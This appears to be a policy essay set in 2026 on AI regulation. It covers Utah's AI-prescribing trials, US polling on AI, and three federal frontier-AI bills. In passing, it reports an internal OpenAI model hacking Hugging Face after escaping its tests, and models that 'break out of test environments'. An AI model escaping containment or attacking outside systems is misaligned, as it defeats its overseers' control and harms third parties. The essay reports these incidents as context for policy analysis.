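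The trial went on, but the state changed it. Under the original contract, Doctronic's software could move to the second stage once it had handled 250 prescriptions in total, so 250 renewals of blood pressure pills might have counted towards renewing antidepressants without a doctor's check. Now it needs 250 in each group of drugs, and the state still has to approve the move. The state also removed two drugs, butalbital and flecainide, and set up a working group with the board to discuss new proposals. The state has not said that the board's objections caused the changes to the contract. If they did, opposition made this use safer without ending it or driving it out of sight.

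In a separate trial that runs until October 2027, Nolla Health's AI issues new prescriptions for mild acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that a doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions daily after they are issued for the next 500, and then checks a weekly sample. Utah's own guide to such trials describes a different schedule, with two doctors at the start, then weekly reviews, then monthly ones, so even a public programme can be hard to follow. Sara Gerke, a law professor, asked whether the software needed federal approval as a medical device, which a state cannot waive.

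There is little evidence yet that patients are better off. About three months into the Doctronic trial, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefits. Outside testers who deliberately tried to mislead the software had found possible weaknesses. The office must foster innovation as well as protect the public, so it has some reason to want the trials to succeed.

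Doctronic chose Utah partly for its welcoming rules and has talked to regulators in Arizona, so the company is moving between jurisdictions. But it is doing so openly, and patients know they are dealing with AI. A ban might have led to less visible uses of AI. A busy doctor could let a chatbot choose the drug and sign whatever it suggested, and the pharmacy would see an ordinary prescription.

### Does the effort move into AI research?

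Employers that hide their hiring software, the police in San Francisco and workers who hide their chatbots all continued the use that people had objected to, but out of sight. These cases are not evidence that opposition to such uses moves effort into AI research automation, which needs different staff, far more computing power and usually a different company.

A frontier developer that lost customers could use its idle chips for its own research, but no study appears to have shown this happening. The growth of research automation at Anthropic is not enough to show it, because frontier developers have strong reasons to automate their research even if the public likes their products.

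A good test would compare how a developer divided its computing power before and after a large country restricted one of its products, and check whether similar developers that had not lost customers changed in the same way. Anthropic has begun to publish some figures on how it uses its computing power, but other developers would have to publish comparable ones before anyone could run the test.

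## Whether distrust of everyday AI becomes support for frontier regulation

If distrust of everyday AI leads voters to back limits on frontier developers, the mismatch claim is wrong in an important way. In autumn 2026 large majorities of Americans wanted limits on AI companies, but it is much less clear that distrust of everyday AI was the reason.

### What Americans said in autumn 2026

In a poll that Quinnipiac University published on 30 September, 73% of US adults were concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. It is easy to agree that something "could potentially" happen, so the 38% who were very concerned may be a better guide to how many people take the danger seriously. In the same poll, 86% favoured requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed AI down, and 9% opposed it.

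When also asked which worried them more, 52% of respondents chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. This difference might affect which laws voters want, since safety tests before release do more to prevent misuse than to stop agents from escaping during a developer's own tests. A legislator who followed the majority might therefore concentrate on released models, although people who fear misuse more may still want rules for models in testing too.

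AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, surveyed 2,140 adults from a randomly recruited panel between 24 and 28 September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. About eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to prioritise protecting workers. But people could rate every item as important, so we can't tell from their answers which they would choose if Congress had time for only one.

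The number of people who want to stop AI depends heavily on the question. When Quinnipiac offered four options on the pace of development, 30% chose to stop work on powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% chose to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found in September that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and that most worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

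Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that works mainly for Democrats, asked just over 2,000 adults whether they would push a button to stop AI from advancing. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports that 58% said they would. That is nearly twice the share who chose stopping in Quinnipiac's poll, probably because a button gives people no way to slow AI down a little.

The Blue Rose poll also asked about futures that AI developers present as success. In it, 65% of respondents did not want a world without work, and 59% did not want to live in a world run by superintelligent AI. Teslo concludes that Americans are rejecting "AI gone right" as well as AI gone wrong. If so, some people may support slowing AI because they don't want what the companies are trying to build, rather than because they have had bad experiences with hiring software or fear an accident.

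Some polls come from campaigners, who have a reason to choose wording that favors their cause and to publish only the results they like. The AI Policy Institute, which advocates AI regulation, found that 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed way to shut AI systems down, and Rep. Lieu's office cited that figure in support of a bill on the subject. But Quinnipiac, which has no such stake, found equally high support for independent safety standards, so campaigners' wording can't explain all of these majorities.

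### What changed after July 2026

*More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is useful here because it repeats questions from earlier polls. Its publisher, Navigator Research, is a progressive polling project that also advises on political messaging. The table's first row comes from Quinnipiac and the other two from Navigator.

| Share of Americans who | Before the July hack | Autumn 2026 |
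|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives | 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September) |
| Want more regulation of AI | 60% (December 2025) | 66% (October) |
| Put AI among the top five issues for the president and Congress | 7% (December 2025) | 21% (October) |

AI became a much bigger political issue while people's expectations for their daily lives hardly changed. By this measure, *growing* distrust of everyday AI cannot explain AI's rise as a political issue.

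Existing distrust of everyday AI might still have contributed. Someone who has spent an hour arguing with her insurer's chatbot may be quicker to believe that AI agents have escaped from a laboratory and to want something done about it. To test this, pollsters would have to question the same people before and after the news, and compare those who already distrusted everyday AI with those who didn't.

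The July hack may not have been the main cause either. Navigator found that 11% of respondents placed AI among their top five issues in August, 16% in September and 21% in October. The share had risen four points in the eight months to August, then rose ten in the next two. OpenAI had admitted its part in the hack on 21 July, so most of the rise came well after the first headlines. During those later months, OpenAI published its full technical report, a researcher publicly resigned from Anthropic, and the midterm campaign peaked. The poll can't separate the effects of these events.

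### Why majorities for regulation do not prove spillover

A person's general attitude to technology could produce both distrust of hiring software and support for frontier rules, even if neither affects the other. Suppose 500 of 1,000 people are wary of new technology. Each wary person has an 80% chance of disliking hiring software and, separately, an 80% chance of supporting frontier rules. For the other 500, both chances are 20%.

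Of the 500 people who dislike hiring software, 400 are wary and 100 are not. On average, 320 of the wary ones and 20 of the others support frontier rules, a total of 340, or 68%. Among the 500 people who don't mind hiring software, the same calculation gives 32%. A pollster would see a gap of 36 percentage points and might call it spillover, although in this example nobody's view of hiring software changed their view of frontier developers.

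Many people who like AI also support regulating it. In Navigator's October poll, 66% of all Americans wanted more regulation, as did 62% of frequent users and 57% of people who loved the technology. If bad experiences with AI were the main reason for wanting rules, support in those two groups should be further below the national figure. Some enthusiasts may have had different rules in mind, such as privacy protections for their own chatbot conversations.

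People also give up nothing by supporting a rule in a poll. Quinnipiac told respondents that safety standards might slow AI development, but most people wouldn't notice if a new model came out slightly later. Respondents might have been less keen if they had been told that their own chatbot would cost more.

AI is also a low priority for most voters. In October, 61% of Navigator's respondents listed inflation and the cost of living among their top five issues, 44% listed jobs and the economy, and 41% listed healthcare. Even if everyone who listed AI also wanted more regulation, they would be only about a third of those who want it (21% out of 66%). A politician might safely ignore the rest, but AI now ranks about as high as crime and taxes, which politicians seldom ignore.

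It is also hard to tell which dangers people have in mind. When Navigator asked for people's top two concerns, 44% chose safety and security, a category that combined scams with dangerous weapons and AI threatening humanity. Someone worried about voice-cloning scams would have given the same answer as someone afraid of extinction.

### What experiments have found

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report an experiment with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Participants compared pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. A proposal could aim to protect people's safety or to promote innovation. Governments or technology firms would write the rules, which would apply nationally or internationally. The researchers combined these features at random to estimate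 how much each affected people's choices.

The aim of a proposal mattered most. People chose safety proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals, about four times the difference that either of the other features made. This gap understates the preference, because both proposals had the same aim in about 43% of the pairs. When the aims differed, people chose safety an estimated 60% of the time.

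The preference for safety was about equally strong for the workplace, where people may encounter AI themselves, and for warfare, where few civilians do. This could be spillover, with people applying what they have learned about AI at work to weapons they have never seen, or it could equally reflect a general attitude to AI. Lundgren and Tallberg varied the proposals, not people's experience of AI, so their experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

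Another of Lundgren and Tallberg's results counts against the idea that anger at technology companies turns into support for regulation. People who saw AI as a greater risk were more likely to say it needed regulating, but their trust in technology firms made no significant difference. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Lundgren and Tallberg's result gives some reason to doubt that this distrust is why so many want safety standards. However, they asked about regulating AI in general, not frontier developers, and ran the survey in December 2025, before the July hack.

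People who expected AI to affect them personally had a stronger preference for safety. This is the closest the survey comes to showing spillover, but the researchers could not assign those expectations at random. Anxiety may lead a person both to expect to lose her job to AI and to want strict rules.

Hoes and Gilardi tested crowding out more directly, though in the other direction, by studying whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. In three experiments published in 2025, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read news headlines about catastrophic risk, immediate harms such as bias, or the benefits of AI. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern.

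This is good evidence that people can worry about both, but weaker evidence that legislatures can act on both. Reading a few headlines also influences people much less than years of news coverage does.

No published experiment appears to have tested whether bad experiences with everyday AI lead people to support frontier rules. Researchers could give half of their participants a true account of a hiring program that rejected a qualified applicant, then ask everyone whether government inspectors should test the models that companies use internally. To see whether concern about everyday AI crowds out concern about frontier AI, they could ask participants to divide ten days of committee time between children's chatbots and frontier models. But reading about someone else's rejection might affect people much less than being rejected themselves.

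### Data centres and the midterms

Opposition to data centres has changed local politics more than any other everyday complaint about AI. It decided nearly all the local referenda in November 2026 and helped shape some midterm races. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, backed a one-year ban on building data centres, which features in a video accompanying Baeza Garcia's *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (2026). By an estimate Masley cites, such a ban would delay AI progress by less than a day, so it would affect catastrophic risk mainly if it led to something larger.

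The people who worry about data centres may be partly different from those who worry about frontier models. In the AP-NORC survey, similar shares of Democrats and Republicans wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control, but the parties disagreed more about minimising environmental harm. A Republican who cares about human control may not object to a data centre. But people also oppose data centres because of noise and electricity bills, and those worries may divide the parties less.

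California licenses driverless cars and also passed SB 53, its law on frontier developers. New York City regulates hiring software, and New York State has the RAISE Act, which also covers frontier developers. Rules on everyday AI did not prevent legislators in either state from addressing catastrophic risk, which is evidence against a strong form of crowding out. The two states are poor evidence of spillover, because both are large Democratic states that regulate many industries, and California is home to several frontier developers.

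The national result is even harder to interpret. Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027, but nearly three times as many Americans listed the cost of living among their top issues as listed AI. AP-NORC also found that 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% thought neither party would do a good job. Voters who saw so little difference between the parties on AI probably didn't choose the Democrats because of it.

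### Three federal bills

*Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) reports that members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September. Most bills never become law, so the number is weak evidence of what will happen. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare the three they consider serious attempts to regulate frontier AI: FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ a great deal on internal deployment.

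| Bill | Main requirement | Does it cover internal deployment? | Progress by 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER | Independent audits and incident reports, without binding federal safety standards | Partly: the July version makes large developers report on catastrophic risk from internal use | July version waiting in House committees, revised version announced |
| MONITOR | Government approval before release | Its approval system applies at release | Introduced in the Senate on 3 December |
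| SAFE | Government-set safety standards, with government testers inside companies | Yes, testing comes before internal deployment as well as release | Discussion draft |

The July version of FRONTIER defines a frontier model by the computation used to train it, with a threshold of 10^26 operations. According to the summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), the bill also has higher tiers based on how much a developer spends on AI, so it combines two of the approaches that Ball and Ramakrishnan compared. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, with sponsors from both parties. Targeted News Service reported that Trahan released a summary of a revised version on 19 November, with the full text to follow. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who co-led the original, has not formally joined the revised version.

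MONITOR's licences apply only at release, which is the same weakness that Toner found in White House policy. The licences would be more useful against people using AI to do harm, a danger that worries most of Quinnipiac's respondents, because most criminals can't use a model until it is released.

SAFE comes much closer to what Toner proposed. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests AI models, require developers to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. The bill would also make developers liable when their models do unintended harm to outsiders, as OpenAI's did to Hugging Face. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety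 Legislation* (2026), the bill would include civil penalties and leave states free to pass stricter rules.

But most of SAFE would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. If METR is right that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that pace continues, the company would make about as much progress in those 18 months as it used to make in three years.

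None of the three bills is close to becoming law. Only SAFE currently has a Republican backer, Celeste Maloy of Utah. Unpassed bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, and President Trump could veto a bill that reaches him. If everyday distrust does lead to frontier regulation, at the federal level it has so far produced only proposals.

### What moved the legislators

The bills' supporters have mostly pointed to AI incidents. Jacobs complained that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments". Her co-sponsor Don Beyer cited recent incidents and experts' warnings. Two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the hack, House members unveiled a "kill switch" bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models.

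Lieu's office also used the hack to argue for a kill switch. It attributed the hack to GPT-5.6 Sol, although a model that OpenAI had built only for internal use did most of the hacking. The office said its bill would deal with *deployed* models that go rogue. If "deployed" means released, the bill could fail to cover internal models like that one. Politicians may still think first of the product they have heard of, even after an internal failure becomes public.

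Legislators, however, were already working on FRONTIER before the public knew about the escape. Trahan's office dated its summary of the bill 21 July, the day of OpenAI's admission, and one of the bill's supporters said in a statement collected by Capitol Releases that they had backed an earlier draft. The hack may have made colleagues more willing to listen, and Trahan has since argued that Congress must act before the next major incident.

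Developers and their staff also influenced Congress. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed a statement called Pacing the Frontier. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. The Office of Rep. Whitesides describes the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act as a direct response to the statement. The bill would have CAISI track how AI systems research and develop later models, the use of AI hardest for outsiders to see. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, also cited warnings from experts and industry executives as a reason to legislate, three months before introducing MONITOR.

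Developers that support regulation in general don't always support strict rules, and a company whose warnings persuade Congress to act can also lobby to limit what Congress does. Anthropic had been circulating its own draft bill to lawmakers, and the draft leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the bill much weaker than FRONTIER and thought it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is now.

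Concern about security has produced faster action than any of the bills, and that action did not require the public to dislike hiring software or driverless taxis. Lieu's office says the Commerce Department used an export law to shut down Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of their hacking abilities. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, and that MONITOR would in effect turn the administration's current approach into law. As Toner noted, the White House's interest in testing models also began with concern about hacking.

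Everyday distrust has a clearer role in the coalition asking for these laws. On 16 September, groups including Consumer Reports, the Institute for Family Studies and Common Sense Media, which works on children's use of media, joined AI safety organisations in writing to Senate leaders. In the letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), they asked for binding safety standards and for independent evaluation of models before both internal and external deployment. Part of their case, which follows the reasoning behind spillover, was that AI companies had repeatedly broken the public's trust by releasing products that endanger users.

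The letter is also evidence against crowding out. It called frontier standards the minimum and listed further rules on children's chatbots among several other measures that deserved attention, although one might expect an organisation that campaigns for children to put chatbots first. But a signature shows what an organisation's leaders think, not its members, and the letter's main reasons for acting were the summer's incidents and whistleblowers. Another consumer group, Public Knowledge, backed FRONTIER after the bill's sponsors changed it to address the group's criticisms, according to Capitol Releases.

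Schiff made a similar argument from social media, which he said Congress had failed to regulate. A parent who has watched a child struggle with Instagram may find that experience a better reason to distrust AI companies' promises than any technical report. This distrust comes from an earlier technology, so it might have led to frontier rules even if everyday AI had caused no trouble.

Public pressure may have most affected how much the bills leave to the states. In July, FRONTIER's supporters promised to replace a "fifty-state patchwork" with uniform rules. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would have imposed a duty of care on AI firms and let the government block unsafe models, but would also have overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Two days later, the coalition objected to any such trade in its letter.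 By December, none of the three leading bills overrode stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. State laws cover chatbots and hiring as well as frontier models, so people who care only about everyday AI had their own reason to want this change. The change may also have lost the bills some Republican support, since uniform national rules were part of what FRONTIER's backers had offered.
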